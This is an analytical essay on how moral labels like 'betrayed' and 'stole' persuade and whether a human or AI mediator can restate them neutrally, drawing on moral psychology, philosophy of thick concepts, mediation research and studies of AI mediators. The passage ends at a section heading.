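Suppose an AI mediator rewrites Ana's statement "Ben betrayed this firm" as "Ana says that Ben owed the firm loyalty after twenty years and did not show it." The new wording is softer but still appeals to loyalty. Its effect depends on why moral appeals persuade people. Feinberg and Willer give three explanations in their 2019 review, and each leads to a different prediction about the rewrite.

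Their main explanation is that people accept a position because they come to see it as serving something they already care about. In the military spending experiment, liberals who read the fairness article became more likely to see the military as an institution that promotes fairness, and this statistically accounted for part of their change of mind. In the official English experiment, which measured values directly, the fairness argument moved people who cared a great deal about fairness but not those who cared less. If this explanation is right, the paraphrase should keep most of its force, because it still connects Ben's conduct to loyalty and so would still move readers who value loyalty. Readers who don't value loyalty would not have been moved by the original either.

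Another possibility is that a familiar moral argument is easier to process. Kidwell and colleagues found that conservatives who read reframed messages about the environment formed stronger intentions to act partly because they found the messages clear and relatable. If so, the effect of a paraphrase depends on how well it reads. A stiff, legalistic paraphrase could weaken Ana's complaint, while a fluent one could make it more persuasive than her original. A rewriter might then help whichever party writes worse, which could be good but is not what designers usually mean by neutral.

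The remaining explanation is that audiences infer something about the speaker from moral language. Wolsko and colleagues found that conservatives responded to reframed environmental messages largely because they thought the source was conservative. A paraphrase in the mediator's voice should weaken this effect, because the reader no longer sees Ana's own words, though they still learn that she cares about loyalty. Group membership cannot be the full explanation, because in another experiment in the review, conservatives gave more support to a Democratic presidential candidate who talked about patriotism and tradition, even though they knew he was a Democrat.

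Emotion complicates all three predictions. In the 2013 experiment, part of the purity text's effect on conservatives came from the disgust they felt. If Ana's reader responds mainly to anger or disgust, a calmer paraphrase should be less persuasive even when it keeps the moral value and the reasons.

The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Feinberg and Willer built their 2015 articles with words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of terms associated with each foundation, so the value and the vocabulary changed together. Most of the support for each explanation comes from relating how people said they felt about a message to their attitudes, which cannot establish what caused the change. A better test would change only the words and keep the value and the reasons the same.

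Some evidence also suggests that moral arguments do not persuade simply by matching people's values. Kodapanakkal and colleagues predicted that people whose attitudes rested on harm would respond more to the harm argument, and people whose attitudes rested on liberty to the liberty argument, but they found no such pattern. The lecture notes *The Argument and Some Objections* raise the related question of why reframing seems to work at all if the evidence that groups differ in their moral values is weak. Reframing may work partly by giving people a reason they had not considered, although Feinberg and Willer found that the novelty of the military spending article explained little once they accounted for fairness.

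### From voters to mediators

Most of this research tests how a one-sided message changes a stranger's opinion about public policy, but a mediator or arbitrator hears from both sides. If Ana appeals to loyalty and Ben to liberty, the two appeals may partly cancel out, or the one that better fits the listener's values may be more persuasive. Experiments with a single message cannot show which is more likely.

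Someone asked about military spending can answer from general values, but an arbitrator has to decide whether the contract barred soliciting clients and whether Ben solicited any. Moral appeals probably have less influence when a document settles the matter than when the mediator has to decide what would be fair. Parties to a dispute also have less to gain than political campaigners from appealing to a different value. Reframing exploits differences between groups, but nearly every mediator can be expected to care about fairness, and both Ana and Ben can appeal to it.

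Parties who get help with writing might start choosing more deliberately which values to appeal to. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) gave 249 American liberals two ready-made environmental messages and asked which they would present to a conservative audience. Most (73%) chose the one that appealed to conservative values, mainly because they expected it to work. Those who refused it tended to want to stay true to their own beliefs. A party who drafts a submission with a language model could easily ask for several versions and send the one most likely to appeal to the mediator.

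The experiments provide the least evidence about moral labels given without reasons. Most of the successful messages gave reasons, often over several hundred words, while Ana's "betrayed" comes without any. The evidence on very short moral messages is mixed. Feinberg and Willer suspect that a study by Day and colleagues found inconsistent effects because its messages were one sentence long, but Van Zant and Moore found that brief moral justifications from leaders increased support for a policy. Neither study tested a thick term like "stole", which both describes and condemns an act.

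## Separating a moral claim from a moral label by rewording

To keep Ana's complaint but remove its rhetorical force, a rewriter has to separate the description of what Ben did from the condemnation of it in words such as "stole". Philosophers have disagreed since the mid-twentieth century about whether this is possible. If it isn't, a paraphrase that drops the condemnation may also change what Ana said happened.

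### Whether a thick term comes apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick terms with thin ones, such as "bad" and "wrong", which evaluate an act but describe almost nothing about it. Someone who hears only that Ben did wrong can't tell what he did. "Selfish" is a thick term because calling an act selfish normally conveys that it was bad, and also describes the person as putting their own interests ahead of other people's.

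R. M. Hare and Charles Stevenson held that the description and the evaluation in a thick term are distinct. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* gives a rough formula for their view. To call something X, where X is a thick term, is to say that it has the purely descriptive qualities A, B and C, and that the speaker approves or disapproves of it because of them. On this account, "that was selfish" means roughly "he put himself first, and I disapprove of that", so a rewriter could delete the second half and lose only the speaker's disapproval.

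One argument for Hare's view is that people can accept a description and reject the evaluation that usually comes with it. Philippa Foot had argued, to the contrary, that anyone who agrees that a remark causes offense by indicating a lack of respect has to agree that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a reply modeled on one of Hare's. By the same reasoning, anyone who agrees that a dance is an overt sexual display would have to agree that it is lewd, and therefore bad in some way. But plenty of people would accept the description and see nothing wrong with the dance. Similarly, Ben can agree that he now works for the firm's former clients and deny that this is wrong.

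Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), agrees that thick terms like "coward" have a descriptive side and an action-guiding side. Facts about the world determine whether the word applies, and when it does, that often gives someone a reason to act. But he rejects Hare's assumption that the descriptive side alone fixes which acts the word covers. If it did, a neutral word could always cover exactly the same acts, and Williams sees no reason to expect that. People extend "coward" to new cases because they understand why cowardice matters. An outsider can learn to do the same without sharing that concern, but has to grasp it imaginatively.

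John McDowell developed a related argument from Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not understand what the members admire. If the word for the virtue were a neutral description with approval added, the outsider could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thinks the outsider would fail because they would not know which similarities between cases mattered.

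"Betray" seems to fit his argument. Telling a friend's secret can be a betrayal, and so can keeping a secret from a friend. The description "acting against the interests of someone who relied on you" covers both, but it also covers a partner who bargains hard over his own exit payment, which few people would call betrayal. A rewriter could add exceptions to the description, but choosing them would require understanding what is bad about betrayal.

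This is a problem for Hare only if separating the two parts requires a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases as the original word. Some later defenders of separation deny that such a description is required. Stephan Burton proposed that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The word's meaning does not determine which instances count, because that depends on the details of each case.

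Burton's version suits a mediator well, because the mediator needs to find out what Ben did on this occasion that Ana calls a betrayal, rather than find a neutral synonym for "betrayed" that would work in every quarrel.

### Condemnation that survives a denial

Both sides of this debate usually assume that the evaluation is part of what a thick term means. Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), argues that general norms of conversation explain the evaluation better. On his account, it is common knowledge that people who call things lewd nearly always disapprove of them. When someone says a show was lewd, the speaker's main point is that the word applies, and listeners take the disapproval for granted.

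Some of his evidence comes from denials and questions. People who reject chastity as an ideal avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" All three sentences seem to convey that chastity is good. If the praise were part of what the first sentence asserts, a denial or a question should remove it. The right context can also suspend the evaluation, as when someone says that a carnival was fun but wasn't lewd, and that they hope it will be lewd next year.

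Flatly denying the evaluation sounds much worse. Most people find it odd to call taking the last piece of cake selfish and then add that there is nothing bad about it. Researchers writing in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* tested such sentences by asking people how contradictory they sounded. The evaluation was harder to cancel than an ordinary conversational hint but easier to cancel than part of a word's literal meaning, a result that neither of the theories they were testing predicted. This is less of a problem for Väyrynen's view than for a theory that treats the evaluation as a mere hint, because he already accepts that speakers cannot cancel it directly.

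If "betray" behaves like "chaste", some common ways of making an accusation neutral are less effective than they seem. A mediator who asks "Did Ben betray the firm?" or says "Ben may have betrayed the firm" has not accepted Ana's account, but still presents loyalty to the firm as the standard for judging him. If Ben thinks that partners owe each other only what their contract requires, he has reason to object to the question as well as to the answer "yes".

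The theories differ about where the evaluation comes from, but they share a practical difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, thick terms rarely seem to have even approximate neutral paraphrases that would work in any context. Neutral-tone software that swaps each charged word for a milder one will therefore often change the description as well as the tone.

### Labels as compressed arguments

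Another approach is to treat a moral label as an argument with most of its steps left out. *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language* (Macagno and Walton, 2010) analyzes the statement "Bob is a traitor. He betrayed his friends' trust" and reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows.

- A traitor is someone who betrays another's trust or is false to a duty. Bob betrayed his friends' trust, so he is a traitor.
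- Traitors are bad, so Bob is bad.
- People who trust traitors risk betrayal, which is undesirable, so nobody should trust Bob.

The first step is an argument from classification, which places a person or act in a category because it fits the category's definition. The second step depends on a shared value, and the third on the consequences of an action. A speaker who says only "Bob is a traitor" can lead a listener through all three steps without stating any of them.

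Macagno and Walton argue that emotive words are often reasonable, and even necessary, in arguments about values. Using them becomes fallacious when it stops the listener from questioning the argument or hides the need to question it. In their later book *The Acts of Defining* (2014), they add that any act of naming rests on a factual premise and a definition, and that a listener can reasonably reject the name by rejecting either one. Ben could reply to "stole" by saying that he never approached the clients, or that nobody can steal a client.

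A label can also assume a fact that is still in dispute. The 2010 article gives the example, "This criminal is charged with the most vicious crime known to humanity." If the defendant has never committed a crime, the word "criminal" takes for granted what the trial has to decide. The assumption stands unless a listener notices it and challenges the word, in which case the speaker has to defend it. Cicero warned of the same move two thousand years ago, using the example of an accuser who dwells on how scandalous it is that Ulysses killed a man as brave as Ajax, when the killing itself is in dispute.

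Speakers who have to defend a label sometimes redefine it instead of offering evidence. Stevenson called this a persuasive definition. The speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force, to redirect people's attitudes. If people use "culture" to praise the widely read, someone who cares more about originality may say that true culture is originality. An illiterate but inventive person then receives the praise that used to go to readers.

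If Ben shows that the contract doesn't mention soliciting clients, Ana might answer that real theft has nothing to do with contracts and means taking what someone else spent twenty years building. People's disapproval of ordinary theft would then carry over to conduct that the ordinary definition doesn't cover. Ben could do the same by saying that true loyalty means loyalty to one's clients. Stevenson also described the reverse move, in which the speaker keeps the description and changes the evaluation. Ben would be doing this if he readily agreed that he poached the clients and said that poaching keeps design firms honest.

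Macagno and Walton accept persuasive definitions only if the speaker defends the definition, uses the word consistently, leaves the other side free to attack the new meaning, and does not present that meaning as the ordinary one. A rewriter could help with the last condition by reporting that Ana uses "theft" to include taking over relationships that someone else built. The mediator would then see that she has proposed a moral view that Ben may not share.

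### Unpacking Ana's words

If a label stands for an argument, a mediator can test it by writing the argument out.

1. Replace the label with its conditions of application, meaning whatever would have to be true for the word to fit this case.
2. Mark which of these conditions the party has asserted, and which the other side disputes.
3. State the norm that leads from the conditions to the conclusion.
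4. Ask whether the conclusion still follows now that the label is gone.

If the conclusion follows, the label was shorthand for a moral claim, and the mediator can weigh that claim without the label. If the conclusion follows only when a disputed condition is true, the mediator should treat that condition as an allegation. If the party cannot supply any conditions, or the conclusion does not follow from them, the label is manipulative. Language models can attempt the third step automatically, but the reasoning is the same when a person does it.

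Stealing roughly means taking something that belongs to someone else without permission. Clients do not belong to anyone, so Ana cannot mean "stole" quite literally. She most plausibly means that the firm had a right to these clients' business. The philosopher Robert Solomon, whom Macagno and Walton quote, makes a similar point when he describes being angry at John for taking his car and remarks in passing that "stealing" would beg the question. Even "taking my car" assumes that the car is Solomon's, which is harmless if John agrees, but Ben does not agree that the clients were the firm's.

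If Ana's grounds are contractual, then by "stole" she means that the contract barred Ben from soliciting the firm's clients and that he solicited them anyway. Ben disputes the first claim, and neither of them has addressed the second. Her argument also relies on the norm that people should keep their agreements and make good the losses they cause by breaking them, which Ben is unlikely to reject. If both claims are true, Ana has a case for repayment whether or not anyone calls it theft, and calling it theft does not help her if either is false. Once Ana has confirmed that this is what she meant, the mediator can drop "stole" without losing any of her argument.

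The replacement still contains norms, because a contract is a set of obligations. Hare's formula requires a purely descriptive part, but a mediator only needs an unpacked version in terms that both Ana and Ben accept. That is possible even if Williams and McDowell are right that no neutral equivalent exists.

"Betrayed" is harder. Under the definition in the Bob example, Ana has to show that Ben broke her trust or failed in a duty to her. Ben would probably accept that she trusted him after twenty years as partners. What he did to break that trust depends on whether he or the clients made the first approach, and when. If Ben courted the clients while he was still a partner and hid it from Ana, she needs only the norm that partners should not secretly work against their own firm, which Ben could hardly object to. But if the clients called him months after he left, the only thing Ana can call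 a betrayal is that he accepted their work. She would then need a much stronger norm that many people would reject, perhaps that someone who leaves a firm after twenty years may never compete with it.

A rewriter can list the conditions for "stole" before anyone knows whether they are true. With "betrayed", the disputed fact determines which norm Ana is relying on, so the rewriter can't finish listing the conditions until someone establishes what happened. The last step also exposes a gap in her argument, because even if Ben did go behind her back, he may owe her an apology rather than money. Ana would have to add that the secrecy cost the firm the fees she wants repaid.

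Ana also writes that fairness requires repayment, which implies that it would be unfair for Ben to keep all the fees. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, suggest that to call a distribution "distributively just" is to say that it is good because of certain features it has as a distribution, without specifying those features. Ana's appeal to fairness is incomplete in the same way, because she has not said what would make a division of the fees fair.

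More facts would not settle this, because Ana and Ben could agree about what happened and still disagree about what each of them is entitled to. The contract might turn out not to cover the question, the clients might have approached Ben after he left, and both partners might agree on how much time and money the firm had spent winning them. Ana could still think it unfair for Ben to keep everything, because the firm paid to build the relationships. Ben could think it unfair to pay for clients who chose him because of his own work.

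A rewriter can state Ana's position more calmly and specifically, as in "The firm's investment in these clients entitles it to a share of the fees." But any version that keeps her claim must include "entitles", "owes", "deserves" or an equivalent. Without such a word, the text only reports who paid for what, and the mediator no longer learns that Ana thinks Ben owes her anything.

The test also applies to Ben's "right to earn a living", although his phrase sounds milder. The condition is that he needs work, and the norm is that nobody should prevent a person from earning a living. Even if Ana accepts both, it doesn't follow that he owes her nothing, because he could pay her a share of the fees and live on the rest. Unless he can add a further reason, such as that the payment would put him out of business, his phrase fails the last step and is as manipulative as "stole" would be if Ana had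 no contract.

### Why sincerity does not mark the line

A moral label can be manipulative even when the speaker believes it, because people can be sincere about what is fair and still favor themselves. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis on fair pay. The experimenters told some participants that they had worked ten hours on a task and another person seven, and told the rest the reverse. Everyone learned that the seven-hour worker had received $25 and then said how much the ten-hour worker should get.

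Participants who had worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, and those who had worked seven said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. Each group could therefore defend its answer, the first by appealing to equal hourly pay and the second as a compromise between the two principles.

Babcock and colleagues tested how this kind of bias affects a legal dispute. They paired 98 MBA students, with one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the defendant would pay the amount a judge had already awarded after reading the same pages. The students did not know that this amount was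 $30,560.

Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and named a fair settlement. A close guess about the judge earned money or points toward a course grade, which gave students a reason to guess honestly. Twenty-six pairs then simply bargained. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than the defendants', and 35% of these pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between their guesses averaged $4,676, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle.

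The instructions for that second group also warned plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that awards are often higher. Some students may have adjusted their guesses because of this warning, but it probably doesn't explain the result by itself. In earlier research by the same researchers, telling people about the bias changed neither their guesses nor their chances of settling. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

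The reported gaps concern predictions of an award, which differ somewhat from judgments of fairness. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews research on fairness judgments, including a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. It concludes that people's judgments of fairness favor their own side because they evaluate information selectively, and that this bias is an important cause of failed negotiations.

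Ana may have read the contract carefully and be certain that it protects the firm, because she gave most weight to the sentences that help her. She would then be sincere in writing "stole", but the label would still be manipulative if the contract contains no such protection. Conversely, a party who cares nothing about loyalty might write "betrayed" purely for effect and turn out to have the emails to support it. A mediator who tried to detect bad faith would be lenient with Ana and suspicious of the party who wrote "betrayed", even though only the latter has a case.

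Asking Ana which conditions she can support might also make her more realistic, because the ones she cannot support are weaknesses in her case. A similar task helped the students, but the experiment did not test this one.

### Whether removing a label takes sides

Ana could object that the rewording favors Ben. "The clients moved to Ben's new business" contains no accusation, and it is how he would describe what happened. Macagno and Walton's discussion of euphemisms supports her. They cite George Orwell's example of officials calling the bombing of defenseless villages "pacification". General words like this mislead because listeners expect speakers to be as informative as the situation requires. Someone who hears that Paul ate some of the chocolates assumes that he left the rest. A mediator who reads that the clients "moved" will likewise assume that nobody has alleged anything worse.

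Keeping the label favors Ana in the same way. "Ben stole the firm's clients" presupposes that the firm had a right to them and leaves Ben to argue otherwise. "Wrongfully took" is softer but presupposes the same thing. No single verb is neutral between the two of them, because they disagree about whether Ben took anything from the firm.

The unpacked version avoids this choice by being longer. It might read: "Ana says that Ben had no right to take on these clients and should pay the firm for them. She has not said whether he approached them. Ben says that the clients were free to choose and that he has a right to earn a living. He has not said whether he approached them, or why this right means he owes nothing." This keeps both Ana's accusation and Ben's reply, and shows the mediator whose claim each one is and what it leaves out.

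Some of Ana's objection remains. Asking for conditions works better for grievances that come with documents, because a contract clause is much easier to list than twenty years of trust. If Williams and McDowell are right, any list will leave out part of what Ana sees in Ben's conduct, because only someone who understands loyalty between partners would recognize it. A mediator may do better to quote "betrayed" as Ana's word, beside the conditions she has given for it. The word will still influence readers somewhat, and Ben could fairly ask the mediator to quote him too.

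## How human and AI mediators restate moral accusations

Most human mediators learn to take out words like "betrayed" when they restate an accusation, so that the other party will keep listening. This can help people agree, but recordings of real sessions suggest that the complaint itself often disappears too. AI mediators seem to do something similar, although researchers have mostly measured other things.

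### The four steps

Trainers teach restatement, which they often call reframing, in slightly different ways. The usual version has four steps.

1. Acknowledge the feeling that the speaker seems to be expressing.
2. Remove the blame, so that the sentence no longer says what the other person did wrong.
3. Name an interest, meaning the need or goal that seems to lie behind the complaint.
4. Check with the speaker that the new version is right.

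Suppose a man says that his neighbor is "a selfish pig who drums all night to spite us." A mediator might reply, "You're exhausted, and you need to be able to sleep on weeknights. Have I got that right?" The reply leaves out the accusations of selfishness and spite, but the man probably loses little, because quiet nights would end his complaint.

Bernard Mayer, in *The Dynamics of Conflict Resolution* (2000), calls the second step detoxification. The mediator keeps the speaker's essential interest and drops the accusation and the inflammatory language. The third step comes from the style of negotiation that Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized in *Getting to Yes* (1981). They distinguish a position, which is what someone says they want or are entitled to, from the interest behind it. Cobb and Rifkin note in *Practice and Paradox* (1991) that Christopher Moore's textbook *The Mediation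 Process* discusses at length the mediator's mandate to uncover hidden interests. If entitlement counts as a position, a mediator who follows this method will look for the interest behind "Ben owes me."

The method does not require anyone to suppress anger. Hale and Gratch cite a survey by Douglas and Coburn in which most professional mediators favored letting people express emotion freely. They also quote Picard and Siltanen, who think emotion leads a mediator to the values a conflict threatens. A mediator who traced Ana's anger to those values would learn what she thinks Ben owed her, not only that she is upset.

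### What became of accusations in recorded sessions

The most detailed evidence comes from Cobb's *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* (1997), which analyzed 30 sessions that researchers had taped in 1990 at five community mediation centers in New England. Of the 30 cases, 13 were family conflicts, 13 were quarrels between neighbors or over money, and four arose in schools. Courts had referred 26 of them.

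Cobb looked for stories of violence, which she defined by their structure. The speaker describes a harm and its cause, says that nobody listened, and tells how they tried to stop it. Twenty-two sessions contained such a story. The definition covers loud music and egg throwing as well as rape and beatings, so it is closer to "serious grievance" than to violence in the ordinary sense. That makes the study more relevant to Ana and Ben than its title suggests.

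Cobb then asked whether each story remained about rights or became about needs. Following the legal scholar Martha Minow, she treats a claim of right as an appeal to a moral code outside both parties that obliges the other person to act. A claim of need connects only the speaker's inner state to what someone else might do about it. In 18 of the 22 sessions, talk of needs replaced talk of rights, and the roles of victim and wrongdoer disappeared. Cobb calls this domestication, and it was no less likely when the violence was more severe.

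One mother told the mediators that a 15-year-old boy had broken into her house at midnight to see her daughter. She already had a restraining order against him, and she said neither the school nor the police had listened to her. By the end of the session, they were discussing the $32.34 it would cost to repair a window screen. The mediators never discussed the rest of her story, partly because the court had sent them only a claim for damage to the screen.

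In another session the change happened gradually. A 15-year-old girl complained that she had no rights at home and wanted an equal say in decisions about her own life, such as her bedtime. Her mother replied that they were not equals. Her father understood the girl's complaint as a request for fuller participation, and her mother then talked about privileges and responsibilities. A mediator told the girl that she had to hold up her end of the bargain and that everything in life is dealing. Each new term was fairly close to the one before, but together they changed her claim from a right to be heard into a deal she had to earn.

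The accusation could also disappear because nobody took it up, as it did in three of the 18 sessions. In the other 15, the mediators and the accused person recast it. Eight of the 18 sessions took place while a restraining order was in force. One of these orders was lifted, and the agreements in the other seven cases did not address the order.

The accusation survived in the remaining four sessions, and three of them still ended in an agreement. In one of those three, a group of teenagers apologized to a property owner, who lectured them about respect before signing. Four sessions are too few to compare settlement rates, but they show that people can settle while one still says the other did wrong.

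Cobb's count depends on her interpretation of each conversation, because vocabulary alone is not enough to classify a statement. She points out that "I need for you to stop hitting me" is phrased as a need but can work as a claim of right. She also collected no data on what mediation meant to the parties. The mother may have felt that the mediators had buried her complaint, or she may have been content to get the screen repaired and go home.

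### Why the mediator's version matters so much

The person who speaks first in a mediation can define the dispute. Garcia (2019), in *Disputants’ Opening Statements and Persuasive Arguments in Mediation*, citing Cobb and Rifkin, describes how this person presents their own position favorably while showing how the other party was wrong. The second speaker then has to answer an accusation instead of just telling a story. Cobb explains that this is difficult because denying, excusing or justifying an act means repeating the story that contains it. For example, if Ben is accused of stealing clients, he cannot deny it without talking about theft.

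Someone outside the quarrel has a much better chance of changing the story than the person accused. In Cobb's sessions, people accused of violence never managed to improve how they were portrayed without the mediators' help. A mediator's restatement can therefore improve how Ben is portrayed when he could hardly do so himself, which is a reason to word it carefully. An AI mediator that collects both statements privately would at least spare Ben having to reply to Ana's version, although the model would still have to read one statement first.

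Mediators tend to think neutrality depends on their own motives. Cobb and Rifkin interviewed 15 mediators for the same project that supplied Cobb's recordings, and found that they explained neutrality through ideas about justice, power and hidden interests. The mediators felt they needed a standard of fairness but could not say what it was. Cobb and Rifkin argue that neutrality depends instead on what happens in the conversation, including how the mediator manages each party's story. If they are right, a mediator with no preference between Ana and Ben could still favor one of them in how she restates what they say.

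The parties sometimes notice how a mediator restates what they said. *Disputing Neutrality* examines a session in which a party accused an experienced professional mediator of bias. The mediator said this had never happened to her before. Possible triggers included how she asked for each side's story and how she represented their positions. The study covers only one of 30 sessions that researchers had videotaped, so it cannot show how often a restatement causes this kind of complaint.

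### The case against restatement, and for it

Trina Grillo, a law professor, made the best-known objection in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). She was writing about California, where parents who disagreed over custody had to go to mediation before a judge would hear them. Grillo argued that mediators discouraged parents from talking about past wrongs, fault and principle, and treated anger as an obstacle. This hurts some parents more than others, even if mediators treat both the same way. A parent with more money or confidence can bargain well without appealing to principle. For the weaker parent, who Grillo thought was often the mother, the other parent's bad behavior may be the best argument available, and she loses it if the mediator treats it as venting.

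Defenders reply that arguing about fault in mediation rarely achieves much, because the mediator has no power to rule on it. In *Dispute Resolution Without Disputing* (1991), Garcia analyzed how people take turns and respond to each other in mediation hearings, and concluded that the way mediation organizes talk lets them resolve conflicts with little confrontation. Cobb is less sure that the format is enough. In an earlier study of accusations in mediation, she found that the exchange of accusations and denials stopped only when everyone, including the accuser, began to describe the accused person's intentions or character positively. Restatement matters more in her account than in Garcia's, because a mediator usually has to start that change.

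The other defense is that parties can reject a restatement they dislike. A man named Bob did this in one of Cobb's sessions. He had attacked a Muslim doctor at the door of a restaurant when the doctor came back to return a pizza with pork on it. A mediator suggested that people might have misunderstood an earlier conversation, which would have made Bob look better, but Bob rejected the suggestion and repeated that he had run out and hit the doctor.

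The same session complicates Grillo's argument because the accuser, the doctor, was more powerful than Bob. Bob was 23 and had little money, and he said that the doctor "could probably buy and sell me 20 times over." Discouraging talk of fault here would help Bob, who was poorer but had also thrown the punch. Grillo's objection is strongest when the weaker party has a well-founded accusation, and a mediator usually cannot tell at the start whether that is so.

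Some parties are also less free than others to reject a restatement. In some California counties, a mediator who failed to get an agreement could recommend a custody arrangement to the court, so parents had good reason not to seem difficult. Ana would be in a similar position if the AI mediator that restated her complaint also proposed the terms.

### What AI mediators do with accusations

In the experiment on the basketball jersey, Hale and Gratch gave human and AI mediators the same list of reasons to intervene: escalating conflict, deadlock, misunderstanding, unreasonable demands, or a request from one of the parties. None of these reasons concerns whether one party has wronged the other. One model read each new message and rated from 1 to 10 whether the mediator should speak. If the score was above 7, a larger model wrote the mediator's message.

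The AI mediator began one message, "I'm hearing Buyer wants a full or partial refund." It added that the buyer also wanted the seller's negative review changed or removed, and that the seller wanted an apology and no refund. Then it suggested two possible trades. This is close to the third step of the taught method, except that it lists demands without looking for the needs behind them. The mediator included the seller's demand for an apology but did not indicate what the seller thought the buyer should apologize for.

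Besides listing demands, the AI mediators asked for clarification and evidence more often than the human mediators did, and they showed more active listening. A request for evidence could help someone turn a moral label into a supported claim. On average, an AI message served about three of the purposes the researchers coded, compared with one for a human message.

Besides calming the sellers, the AI mediators seemed to help them get better deals when the two sides cared about different things. The effect on the seller's score was significant (p = 0.04), and the effect on the combined score narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). A grievance affects these scores only if it corresponds to one of the four issues being negotiated. Sellers divided 100 points among the issues beforehand, giving an average of 39 to avoiding a refund and 15 to receiving an apology. A seller who wanted the buyer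 to admit to posting a dishonest review could express that only by giving points to an apology or to removing the review.

The small number of points for an apology may understate how much it matters. In one dispute with a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer agreed to return it. The deal still collapsed. The seller wanted an apology for the dishonest review, and the buyer refused to give one unless the seller admitted a mistake. The mediator had found a workable trade, but the two sides still disagreed about who was in the wrong. (A human buyer might have behaved differently from the model that played this one.)

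Lower negative emotion is also hard to interpret. A seller might sound calmer because the mediator understood the accusation, or because the seller gave up on it. Earlier studies that Hale and Gratch describe have the same limitation. In one, raters preferred a model's mediation messages to those of novice humans, but the raters were outsiders with no complaint of their own that a message could leave out.

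Two Chinese projects evaluate AI mediators on a larger scale. One of them, *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), used language models to reconstruct dialogues from 972 real cases in published books on mediation, and labeled the mediator's turns with 11 strategies. In an example of "strategic ambiguity," the mediator tells a husband that quarrels are normal for a young couple and "there's no need to dwell on who's right or wrong." In an example of another strategy, the mediator appeals to gratitude by reminding Xiao Xu that Xiao Kang was there when he was in dire need of help. A mediator trained on these dialogues could learn to dismiss one party's moral claim and press another's.

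Wei and colleagues score mediators partly by how far the parties move through four stages, which they adapted from a theory of how people change their behavior. The score is the parties' average change in stage from beginning to end, so it includes movement that a count of settlements would miss. But a mediator could get the same score whether it talked someone out of a justified accusation or got the other side to answer it.

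*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring lost claims. The researchers had language models play both the parties and the mediator in more than 14,000 simulated mediations, based on 330 real civil disputes. One test compares the points of contention that the AI mediator identifies with a list that people had checked. In another, legal experts compared simulated and human mediations of 20 disputes. On "claim coverage," a criterion for the mediator's final solution, the experts saw no difference in 17 disputes, preferred the human mediation in two and preferred the simulated one in one.

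This suggests that the AI mediators did not overlook what the parties asked for. But a solution can cover a claim for money without mentioning the wrong that was supposed to justify it. If Ben paid Ana half the fees "to help both businesses move forward," an expert might well say the solution covered her claim. On "fairness awareness," the experts preferred the human mediation in five disputes and the simulated one in two, which is too small a difference to mean much.

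None of these studies of AI mediators measured how many of the parties' moral claims survived the mediator's restatement. Cobb's count of 18 sessions out of 22 is the closest, but it covers human mediators and classifies whole sessions, so it can't show which restatement lost the claim. Hale and Gratch already have the transcripts and a model that labels each mediator message, so they could probably add such a count without a new experiment. Researchers have measured how models change the moral content of text they rewrite outside mediation, but summarizing text for a reader is a different task from replying to an angry person.

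### Ana's accusation, restated

A mediator who followed the four steps might say to Ana: "You're hurt, and after twenty years that's understandable. The clients left when Ben did, and that was a blow to the business. It sounds as though you need the firm to be financially secure, and you'd like Ben to recognize what the two of you built. Have I got that right?"

| Part | Ana's statement | The restatement |
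|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Ben took the clients | The clients left |
| What was wrong | Betrayal and theft | Nothing; Ana is hurt |
| Why it was wrong | Loyalty, ownership, fairness | No reason |
| What should happen | Ben should repay | The firm should be secure, and Ben should recognize its history |

The mediator's version leaves out so much of Ana's demand that it could be satisfied without Ben paying her anything. A bank loan or a few new clients would make the firm secure, and Ben could write a warm letter about the old days. Ana would then have everything on the mediator's list. Her original demand was for money from Ben in particular, on the ground that he had wronged her.

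If the mediator keeps Ana's word "betrayed" but restates it as a feeling, Ben still doesn't have to answer the accusation that he betrayed the firm. He can sincerely agree that she feels betrayed and deny that he did anything to betray her.

The mediator could likewise restate Ben's "right to earn a living" as a need for steady income. Ben would lose less than Ana from this seemingly fair treatment because he already has the clients. If neither side's moral claim survives, he keeps them unless he chooses to give something up, so Ana needs a reason why he should.

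Checking with Ana may not catch the problem either. She is hurt, the clients did leave, and she does need the income, so she could honestly answer "yes." Bob could correct his mediator because the suggestion misdescribed what he had done. It is harder to notice when a list of true statements leaves out the important one, especially when the person reading it out is being kind.

A mediator in the style of the jersey experiment might write, "I'm hearing that Ana wants repayment, while Ben wants to keep the clients; would you both consider sharing the first year's fees?" This is colder than the four-step version but keeps more of Ana's case, because Ben would still be the one paying. It leaves out why he should pay, which the mediator could add in one sentence: "Ana thinks that Ben owed it to the firm not to take its clients." Ben may not like hearing that, but he would know which accusation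 he has to answer.

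## How language models alter moral content when they paraphrase or summarize

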